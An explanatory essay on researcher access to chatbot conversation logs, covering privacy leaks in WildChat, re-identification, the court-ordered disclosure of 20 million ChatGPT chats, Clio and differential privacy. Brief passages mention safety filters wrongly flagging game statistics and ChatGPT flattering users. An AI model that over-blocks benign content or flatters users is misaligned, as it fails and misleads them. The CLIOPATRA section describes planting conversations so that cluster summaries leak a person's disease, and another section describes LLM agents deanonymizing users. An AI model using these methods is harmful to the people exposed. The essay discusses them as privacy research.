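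WildChat links conversations from the same address, so researchers could also study how people change. Zhu and colleagues, cited by Hicke and Tomlinson, found that WildChat users settle into a way of phrasing requests within their first three to five conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson analysed about 12,000 Copilot users themselves and also found that individuals changed very little. Copilot's users as a group moved towards more complex tasks during 2024, mainly because new users behaved differently. These results suggest that people may not discover better uses by themselves.

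*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used 100,000 English transcripts from WildChat to study ordinary ways AI fails its users. The sample excluded immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit.

Reading a million conversations is impractical, so *WildVis* (2024) introduced a public search tool for both datasets. Visitors from 962 IP addresses used an early version more than 18,000 times in two months. The tool makes it easy for researchers to find examples of misuse. It also lets anyone search strangers' conversations by keyword, so how well the data was cleaned matters a great deal.

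### Personal information in the published text

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) checked WildChat for personal information and sensitive topics. They took 5,000 English conversations, one per hashed address, and ran them through a commercial Microsoft detector that recognises more than 20 kinds of personal information, including names, email addresses and passport numbers. They reviewed the results by hand and dropped the categories with too many errors. They then had GPT-4 label what each user was trying to do and whether the conversation touched on a sensitive topic. They checked 20 conversations for each label and found that GPT-4 was right 89% of the time on tasks and 87% on topics.

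WildChat's creators had already removed personal information with Presidio, a rule-based tool that often misses details in an unusual format. The second detector still flagged something in over 70% of the conversations. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive matter that such detectors don't cover, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Personal details also appeared in unexpected places. The detector flagged 48% of translation requests, presumably because people paste in whole letters and documents, and 16% of requests to edit code. Mireshghallah and colleagues also found a real passport number and access codes that programs use to connect to services such as Telegram.

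The 70% figure does not mean that 70% of users were exposed. Most of the flagged items were names of people and organisations, and many of the names appear in stories and may well be fictional. The detector also mistook some programming commands for web addresses. The rarer categories are more worrying, because nearly all the email and street addresses were correctly labelled and many belonged to real people.

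Some of the people identified in WildChat never used it. One user pasted in a business email that named a negotiating partner and gave the price he had accepted. Mireshghallah and colleagues changed the names before printing the email. The user had agreed to publication but the partner had not, and no consent form for users can solve that problem, which also affects data donation.

### Why removing names is not enough

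Even a detector that removed every name, address and number would still leave people exposed, as AOL's 2006 release of search records shows. AOL, then a large internet provider, posted the records on its research site for academics to use. The World Privacy Forum (2006), in its complaint about the release, counted 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts over three months. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, but the number stayed the same across searches, so anyone could read everything searched from a given account.

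New York Times reporters traced user No. 4417749 in search data that AOL had released. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes them as reporting that this user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people called Arnold, and homes sold in a particular housing development. The reporters soon reached Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who recognised the searches as hers. AOL took the data down and apologised, according to iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records*, but could not recover copies people had already downloaded.

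None of those searches identified her alone, but together they did. Some arithmetic shows how quickly this happens. Take a city of 500,000 people and a user who mentions three things about herself:

- She has a job that 1 person in 1,000 holds, which leaves 500 people.
- She gives her birth year, which 1 person in 80 shares, which leaves about 6.
- She has one further trait, such as a particular illness, that 1 person in 10 has. The expected number is now about 0.6.

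We know that she fits the description, so an expected number below one means that, on average, fewer than one other person in the city also fits it. The chance that she is the only one is about 54%. A fourth trait held by 1 in 10 people would raise that chance to about 94%.

The calculation assumes that the traits are independent, so a person's job can't help predict her age or health. This is often false. If everyone in that job is between 30 and 50, a birth year in that range leaves about 25 of the 500 people rather than 6, and the third trait leaves two or three. An unusual combination can identify someone from fewer traits. If she is the only one in her profession still working at 75, her job and birth year are enough. Latanya Sweeney showed with real data that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

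For years, the labour of identifying people from their text gave them some protection, because somebody had to read the text, guess which details mattered and search for a match. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave that work to language models in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. The agent named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

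These people had not been hiding their identities, so the rate is probably higher than it would be for careful users. A second test used data closer to chatbot logs, partly redacted transcripts published by Anthropic in which an AI interviewed 125 scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who discussed past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of these to be right, though they could not confirm every match. So at least 7% of the 125 scientists were probably identifiable despite the redactions, using models that are now about a year old.

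The risk depends heavily on how much somebody writes. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments in one film forum on Reddit with their comments in others, using only the films they discussed. With the system set to get nine in ten guesses right, it found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

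This puts WildChat's heaviest users at risk. The hashed address links a user's conversations much as AOL's account number linked a user's searches, although several people may share a connection and one person may use several. Deleting the hashes would make the dataset safer, but researchers could then no longer study how people's habits develop. Removing every revealing detail from the text would harm research even more, because a question about drug doses means little without the person's age and illness. Lermen and colleagues also cite a study of medical records and chatbot conversations in which an attacker could still infer sensitive facts from text that commercial tools had cleaned.

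Cleaning the text can still help. Language models can anonymise text better than fixed rules, and an earlier study found that they were poor at identifying people in anonymised court decisions. But a publisher has to guess what attackers will be able to do for as long as copies exist, and attackers' tools keep improving. Publishing a company's raw logs without its users' agreement is therefore hard to defend. There is a much stronger case for letting researchers work on the same logs in a secure room, or for giving de-identified logs to a few people under a court's protective order, because somebody can limit what they do and who keeps a copy.

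### Vicuna and the secrecy argument

The other reason companies keep logs private is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The standard example is Vicuna, which Nicholas says reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance for $300 after training on 70,000 conversations that people had posted on the site ShareGPT.

The Vicuna Team (2023) made more modest claims in its own post. It compared Vicuna with ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 80 questions, using GPT-4 to score each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, which was 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging programming and mathematics, which were also weak points of Vicuna. The $300 covered only the final stage of training. Meta had already used 135,000 hours of processor time to train the underlying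 Llama model.

Later results from the same group suggest that the shared conversations mostly taught the model how to behave in a chat. Zheng and colleagues report that a later, smaller Vicuna scored 6.17 on a conversation test, against 3.95 for the Llama 2 model it was built on, while the score on a broad knowledge test rose only from 42.4 to 49.8. They also trained two models on parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The one trained on OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers scored 6.03 on the conversation test, and the one trained only on open models' answers scored 5.86. The gap is small, and the first model was also trained on more text.

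Distillation is still a real commercial threat, and newer models have better answers to copy, but a competitor doesn't need a company's logs to do it. A dataset listed on AlphaNeural pairs users' questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M with answers that its makers collected from GPT-5 through OpenAI's ordinary API. Buying text this way can be cheap. The commercial answers and prompts in Zheng and colleagues' experiment came to 33 million tokens, which would cost $330 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. Somebody who did not want to pay could start with the public conversations in *sharetrawl*, which has more than three times as many as Vicuna's developers used.

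Logs would still give a competitor information that is harder to buy, including what millions of paying customers want, which answers they rejected, and possibly the model's hidden reasoning and tool use, both of which the GPT-5 dataset lacks. A company can also close an account that buys suspicious quantities of answers, but it can do nothing about a dataset that others have already downloaded. These are good reasons not to publish full logs in bulk. They are much weaker reasons to deny vetted researchers counts, metadata or supervised access to a sample, because none of these gives a competitor much to train on.

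Releasing only the prompts could help address a company's secrecy concern, since competitors would want to copy the answers, but it would expose users because the prompts contain most of what they reveal about themselves. Researchers also need both prompts and answers to tell whether a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice.

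## The court order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Lawyers and their experts in a copyright dispute have obtained more of OpenAI's usage logs than any outside researcher is known to have seen. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI products. In April 2025 the courts combined about a dozen similar cases before District Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

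The main question is whether the training was fair use, meaning copying that US law allows without the owner's permission. The news publishers also say that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for its users, and the logs are the only record of how often it has done so. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a process called discovery. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled first on the disputes about logs. Stein could overturn her rulings only if they were clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so his approval does not mean he would have ruled the same way.

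### The order to keep deleted chats

The first dispute was over logs that OpenAI had deleted. After months of argument, Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, including chats that users had chosen to erase. The publishers argued that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are especially likely to delete the evidence.

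OpenAI (2025) objected in June that the order overrode the privacy decisions of hundreds of millions of users without any evidence to justify it. Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That is plausible, but people also delete chats about their health or their marriages, and nobody had measured how common each reason was. A few users tried to join the case to object, but the courts turned them away because they were not parties to it (*OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats*).

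The two sides later agreed to end the preservation duty. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed in October, allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion as of 26 September but required it to keep the data it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the retained data excludes data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and that OpenAI must continue saving outputs from accounts the two sides agreed on.

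For about four and a half months, deleting a chat did not reliably erase it. Keeping logs longer for research would also conflict with users' choices to delete their chats.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024, the publishers had first asked for logs related to their own content. OpenAI answered that it could not simply search for them. It compresses conversations for long-term storage, which leaves only a little metadata searchable, such as the date. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of the Times, so the parties agreed to use a sample.

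The publishers and OpenAI disagreed about how many conversations OpenAI should provide. According to the appeal that OpenAI (2025) filed in December 2025, the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion in May, OpenAI offered 20 million in June, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting 20 million.

Part of this argument was statistical. OpenAI had relied on Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size:

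n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here n is the number of conversations, p is the share that contain relevant material, e is the acceptable error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The publishers and their expert had estimated p at 0.001% to 0.006%. If p is 0.001%, 20 million conversations would include about 200 relevant ones, enough to estimate p to within about 14% of its true value. The error would fall to about 6% with 120 million conversations and to just under 2% with 1.4 billion. The publishers therefore gave up some precision, but a sample of a few thousand would probably have contained nothing useful to them.

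Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample consists of random consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business, education and API customers. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample also excludes temporary and deleted chats. So the sample OpenAI later handed over does not include the chats it had to save in mid-2025.

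In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample, while OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations that matched their works. Wang's *Order* of 7 November required OpenAI to give the publishers all 20 million conversations by 14 November or within seven days of finishing the de-identification. On 3 December Wang refused to reconsider, and the next day extended the order to the authors suing over books. Stein upheld the rulings on 5 January 2026. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied.

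| Date of order | Conversations covered | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Chats it would otherwise delete from then on | Keep them; the duty ended on 26 September 2025 |
| 7 November 2025 | 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024 | Give them to the news publishers |
| December 2025 | The same 20 million | Give them to the authors as well |
| 9 March 2026 | 88 million more, from before OpenAI had a filter against reproducing protected text | Produce them |

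Wang gave little explanation for the last order but promised a fuller opinion later, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### What protects the users

Sampling limits how many people the disclosure affects, because OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs and most were left out. Heavy users get less protection. If the pool held 20 billion conversations, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, but a user with 500 conversations had about a 39% chance that at least one was selected. Still, randomly sampling single conversations makes it hard to assemble one person's history, as reporters did to identify a user in AOL's search records.

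De-identification is meant to stop a reader from learning whose conversation it is. OpenAI removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers. But it told the court in two sworn declarations that its process was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, source code or a trading strategy. Its public page, however, describes a process intended to remove or mask personal identifiers "and other private information". The declarations are probably more reliable, although OpenAI had an interest in stressing the weaknesses of its process while it was fighting the order.

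A protective order is a court order that limits what the parties may do with evidence they receive. It protects against publication of the chats and their use for other purposes, and the court can punish a lawyer who breaks it. But it cannot prevent the initial disclosure to the other side. OpenAI made this point by citing a 2010 appeals court decision, which found that a protective order did not sufficiently protect the people recorded in wiretapped calls.

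OpenAI also controls how the other side reads the logs, and says it has tight access controls to prevent the Times from copying and printing material that isn't directly relevant to the case. These controls make it harder for a reader to take the whole collection, or for a thief to find it on a law firm's computers, but they do little to protect a user if one of the readers is their landlord or former colleague.

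### OpenAI's objections and the judges' answers

OpenAI argued that at least 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' works. Wang answered that those conversations still mattered to OpenAI's defence, which relies partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to news articles. The publishers were entitled to test that claim. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the wider logs could also show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' works.

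This is a good answer on relevance, but the law also requires demands for evidence to be proportionate to the needs of the case. OpenAI had proposed a narrower method in October 2025. It would search the 20 million conversations for agreed terms and for runs of words that match the publishers' articles, then hand over the hits. Automatic classifiers would label the rest by type, and the publishers would see the labels but not the text. The publishers said little against this except that the search terms might reveal their lawyers' confidential preparation, known as "work product".

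Wang found that producing the full sample would place only a minimal burden on OpenAI and its users, and did not discuss the alternative. Stein saw no error in that. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* quotes him as writing that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome route.

The publishers would have had to trust the classifier's labels, much as researchers must when a company runs queries for them. But they could have checked the labels on a random sample of 10,000 conversations, which would have shown the classifier's error rate to within about one percentage point. Neither judge seems to have considered this compromise. This approach would have been less useful than access to all 20 million conversations for finding copied passages in an unexpected form.

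Both judges accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but held that the safeguards were enough. OpenAI relied on the wiretap case, in which the appeals court had told a judge to weigh the privacy of hundreds of innocent people before releasing their calls. Stein distinguished that case because ChatGPT's users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, whereas people on a tapped line do not know that anyone is recording them. But it is hard to see why users' choice to share their conversations with OpenAI should settle whether a newspaper's lawyers may read them.

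OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment is perhaps its strongest. Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's logs from an internal tool built on OpenAI's models, after the newspaper objected that they contained private information. OpenAI asked why people outside the case should get less protection than the Times, which is a party to it, and said Wang had not explained the difference in either order.

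Wang also pointed to a music publishers' case against Anthropic, in which the court had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to produce the sample, so that court never had to weigh the privacy question. In a November letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI warned of a "dangerous precedent" and said that courts do not let plaintiffs suing Google read through millions of Gmail accounts. A ruling on one set of facts does not bind other courts, but it will surely encourage other plaintiffs to request similar data.

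### What the logs showed

Some of the results are public because OpenAI cited them when it asked Stein for judgment without a trial. According to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, its expert searched the 20 million conversations and found 24 that reproduced the publishers' text word for word, or about one in 830,000. The publishers' earlier estimates implied 200 to 1,200 matches. Because the count is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 36 per 20 million through chance alone.

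OpenAI reports that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. The Intercept's figure equals less than half a conversation in 20 million, so its expert must have used a larger set or counted something other than conversations. The longest passages OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) reports that, in the authors' cases, OpenAI puts the share of logs containing text from their books at no more than 0.00007%.

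The experts also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 chosen articles and got back 2.3% of their content on average. Experts for three of the publisher groups used over 250 million prompts, some on non-public models, and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works. The models can therefore reproduce some protected text when experts try to extract it, but the logs suggest that ordinary users rarely received it.

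However, all these numbers come from one side's brief. Counting exact copies also misses close summaries, which the publishers complain about too. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse requests for copies and later added a filter, so the 88 million older logs might have a higher rate.

The publishers also dispute that the record is complete. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and for concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If OpenAI had such tools, that would undercut its early explanation of why it could not search the logs. OpenAI rejects the accusations, as 24matins reported in *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

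Stein had not ruled on fair use by mid-November 2026. Both sides had asked him to decide the main questions without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

### Access for litigants, not researchers

The case removes one practical objection to research access by showing that a large developer can unpack, de-identify and share 20 million conversations under controls. OpenAI needed about four months to prepare them. OpenAI says it always de-identifies logs before analysing their content, so it already had many of the tools it needed. A research sample could be far smaller unless the researcher was looking for something as rare as a copied news article.

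But discovery gives rights only to the parties in a lawsuit. A university team that wants to study how ChatGPT responds to suicidal teenagers has no claim to bring, and even the publishers, who had one, waited more than eighteen months for their logs. An academic can get access as a party's expert, but then works on that party's questions. An expert who noticed dangerous medical advice in a chat would not be free to publish it, because the protective order covers the evidence regardless of what it reveals.

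Nobody asked users for permission to share their chats. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that they received no notice and had no say, though it wrongly equated 20 million chats with 20 million people. Asking them all would have been difficult after OpenAI had removed the names, and a sample of only those who agreed would have been less representative. A research scheme could tell users in advance and let them opt out, which a court dealing with chats from 2022 could not do.

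The results may also stay hidden from the public. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that traffic figures and revenue comparisons are blacked out in the public versions of the September filings. The rates from the logs became public only because OpenAI found them helpful to its argument, and if the parties settle, the full expert reports behind those rates may never be released.

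## Studies that companies run on their own logs

OpenAI had to give the publishers' lawyers the text of its users' conversations. When a company studies its own logs, it can keep the text private and publish only totals and short descriptions. Software sorts each conversation into a category, and the company reports each category's size. Much of what the public knows about how people use chatbots comes from such studies, mainly by Anthropic and OpenAI.

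### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio so that its staff could study millions of conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*. Suppose a user pastes in an eviction notice with names and an address and asks Claude how to respond.

1. A small Claude model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. Each answer is a "facet". The model has instructions to omit private details, so the facet here might be "help with responding to an eviction notice". Clio computes simple facets, such as the number of messages, without a model.
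2. A second model turns each facet into a list of numbers, so that facets with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the conversations into clusters. The eviction chat probably joins others about disputes with landlords.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts. One person with a hundred chats about the same lawsuit cannot form a cluster alone.
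4. A larger Claude model looks at a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to leave out anything private.
5. Another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the clusters that fail.

Clio then arranges the clusters, which may number in the thousands, into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

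Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. In a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro users, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. Conversations in Japanese were unusually likely to be about elder care.

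The minimum sizes protect users but remove the cases that matter most to people who study harm. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic's safety staff therefore use a different version, without the minimum sizes or the final privacy check, and can trace its results to individual accounts. They used it to find a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines. They also found that Anthropic's safety filters were flagging combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons as harmful. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results, so outsiders can't use the version of Clio that is best at finding misuse.

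### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic uses the same approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. Earlier editions used one-week samples; the March 2026 edition covered 5 to 12 February. Anthropic (2026) sampled some conversations every day for the latest edition, published in June, which let it track use by the hour. Personal conversations rose from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

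The June edition also classifies Claude's outputs. The most common were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). These figures don't measure the quality of the outputs. The January edition did include a measure of Claude's success, but Anthropic based it on Claude's own answers to questions about the transcripts.

Anthropic also linked the logs to a survey for the first time. It took up to 20 recent sessions from each of about 9,700 people who had answered questions about their jobs. Users who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security than those who worked through tasks with it. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be because enthusiasts delegate more. The sample was also far from typical of the workforce, since only 12% of respondents were women and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics.

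The survey is valuable because logs don't record what happened after a chat ended. Researchers who study harm could use the same design to ask people whether they had followed a chatbot's medical advice and what happened as a result. But outsiders would need Anthropic's help to do this, and the company has so far used the method to study work. Its newest study is also about work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions and published the results on 5 November 2026.

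### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

OpenAI's economists and outside academics, including David Deming of Harvard, published *How People Use ChatGPT* as a working paper in September 2025. OpenAI describes it as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations. The catalogue Empirical Economics of AI lists the classified sample as about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025. The sample covers the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro), so it provides little evidence about use through company accounts.

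The researchers removed personal information from the messages and used language models to classify them. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), no human read any of the messages, and the models could see up to ten earlier messages for context. A message such as "Make it shorter" is hard to interpret without that context. The team tested its classifiers on WildChat, but their accuracy may differ on ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

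To compare people with different jobs and levels of education, the researchers linked the messages to other records about the same users. They did this in a data clean room and could take out only totals. Strict thresholds blocked results for small groups.

Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up about 80% of ChatGPT use. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Writing was the most common use at work, and much of it involved editing or criticising text that the user supplied. Gizmodo also highlighted a closing gender gap among frequent users. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* adds that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by mid-2025.

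These facts are useful, and no outsider could have established them. The rise in personal use, for example, makes it more important to know how ChatGPT handles questions about health and relationships. But a category such as "practical guidance" includes both good and dangerous advice, and OpenAI would have to analyze the same logs differently to separate them.

### Questions from outside researchers

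In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let METR, a group at Stanford and one at Oxford ask their own questions through Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks (those that affect others or are hard to undo). Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

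The partners had a good deal of independence. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude. The researchers were free to publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of each group's clusters, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards, and gave a reason each time. It also released the groups' data to the public.

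However, Anthropic chose groups it already knew, and its own staff made the final decision on what data to share. Three projects are also too few to show how the company would treat a proposal it disliked.

A more basic problem is that the partners couldn't read the conversations behind their results. Claude answers each research question for every conversation, and a badly worded question produces misleading categories. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks to address this. The partners tested theirs on WildChat instead, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withdrew the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions for this reason.

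The appendix describes how these errors affect research on harm. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. It may call a correct answer "overconfidence" because the answer had no caveats. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Tamkin and colleagues had measured Clio's accuracy on topics, but not on judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which were central to the Oxford study. Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is, which is what Nicholas wanted usage data for in 2024.

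Anthropic recommends giving Claude a "nothing notable" option and using fixed categories rather than open-ended clusters when researchers want to measure frequency. These changes would make the counts more accurate, but someone would still have to check the counts against real conversations.

### Differential privacy and small counts

Clio's safeguards make leaks less likely, but nobody can calculate how much risk remains. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply it to chat logs and give the standard definition. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a set of logs into a published result. Let x and x′ be two sets of logs that are identical except that one contains one extra conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every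 set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. The term δ allows for a small extra probability beyond that factor, and it is zero in the example below. The limit holds regardless of what else an attacker knows, which cannot be guaranteed by instructing a language model.

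Suppose a company wants to publish the number of conversations in which its chatbot encouraged self-harm. One conversation can change this count by at most 1, so the company can satisfy the definition by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution (a curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 1/ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, which is about 2.8 at ε = 0.5.

The noise is the same size whatever the true count, so 2.8 hardly matters if there were 50 cases (it is less than 6% of the total), but it is over half the total if there were 5. The noise can also make a published count show cases when there were none. A true count of zero comes out as 5 or more about 4% of the time, so if a company published counts for 1,000 kinds of harm that had never occurred, about 40 would appear to have at least five cases.

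Strong privacy therefore hides the rare harms that researchers most want to count. The problem is small counts rather than low rates. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations produces 200 cases in 20 million, and noise of 2.8 would barely affect that total. But researchers will usually want to divide the 200 cases by month, age group or model version, and the resulting counts soon become small.

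Each additional question makes the problem worse, because the answer reveals a little more about the same people. If 100 overlapping counts split a total ε of 0.5 equally, each gets 0.005, and the standard deviation rises to about 283, which is larger than even the count of 200 cases. Protecting a person rather than a single conversation also takes more noise. If each user can contribute up to 20 conversations to a count, the noise must be 20 times as large.

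*Urania*, a paper by Google researchers, shows how a company could apply the idea to text. Its system clusters conversations with a differentially private version of k-means, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and discards any cluster whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. A model writes the final summary from the most frequent keywords alone, so the privacy guarantee does not depend on whether any model follows its instructions.

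The summaries still conveyed meaningful patterns of use, and the system resisted a simple privacy attack better than a simplified copy of Clio did. But the summaries lose detail, because a new kind of harm can't appear in one if no keyword describes it, and the size threshold removes small clusters much as Clio's does. The privacy guarantee covers single conversations, so somebody with hundreds of chats gets weaker protection.

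### An attack on Clio

The case for a formal guarantee became stronger in 2026, when Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, published an attack on a copy of Clio that they had built themselves. An attacker who knows a few facts about someone plants conversations in the logs, in the hope that Clio will group them with that person's chat and reveal a private detail in the published summary. The researchers hid invented medical chats among 1,000 real ones from WildChat and tried to discover each patient's disease. (*CanaryBench* (2026) is another stress test for leaks in cluster summaries.)

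When Claude models ran the copy of Clio, an attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom named the right disease in 39% of cases. A language model that guessed from the same facts without Clio's output was right in 22%. A more cautious version of the attack gave an answer for only 17% of the patients, but every answer was correct. Annamalai and colleagues also found that a model checking the summaries for privacy missed major leaks.

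The attack succeeded less often on larger samples. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it revealed the disease in 26% of chats in a sample of 1,000, 8% in a sample of 10,000 and 2% in a sample of 100,000. Anthropic's pilot used samples of 250,000.

Anthropic had commissioned a privacy audit of the pilot's data from a team at Imperial College London. In two weeks, the team could not identify any users, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Because the team worked from finished clusters, it could not test the effect of planted conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know the research question or the dates of the sample in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher in the programme, or someone who knows one, might know both.

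A rough calculation favours Anthropic on the practical risk. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, the number used in the experiments. The target's chat would also have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, its overall chance of success against a given chat would be 1 in 50,000. That is low, but the attacker could try many targets, and Annamalai and colleagues cite a claim that malicious actors already send Claude millions of conversations. The attack is better evidence that Clio lacks a privacy guarantee than that its published data has exposed anyone. Kairouz, who co-wrote the attack paper, also co-wrote *Urania* and so has an interest in the rival approach, but the results don't depend on that.

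### Who can check the answers?

The main objection to company-run studies is that the company picks the questions and nobody outside can check the answers. Anthropic concedes the first point, writing that analyses by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions". The Economic Index and OpenAI's study support this point. Both are informative about work and everyday use, but neither was designed to count the people harmed by a chatbot. The pilot shows that a company can let outsiders choose the questions without giving them access to any conversations.

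Classifier errors matter most when a harm is rare. Suppose that 250 conversations in a sample of 250,000 contain dangerous medical advice, and that a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 2,750 conversations, of which only 9% are real cases. A company that published that total would overstate the harm elevenfold, even though its classifier was right 99% of the time. Another classifier might miss most of the real cases, and readers couldn't tell from the published figure.

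An independent reader could discover the first error by reading 100 of the flagged conversations. Finding missed cases would take more reading, but the reader could start with conversations that the classifier nearly flagged. For either check, someone outside the company must see some real chats. Company-run studies protect privacy much better, since nobody outside has to read the other 249,000 or so conversations, and I would keep that protection for studies of broad trends. For counts of serious harm, it seems worth letting a few vetted readers see a small sample.

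### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media on 14 September 2026, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and rate the answers. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations, and their work includes teaching ChatGPT to flatter its users less. Cox based the report on leaked internal documents and on prompts that 404 Media had seen. The report makes it harder for companies to maintain that users' conversations are too private for any outsider to read.

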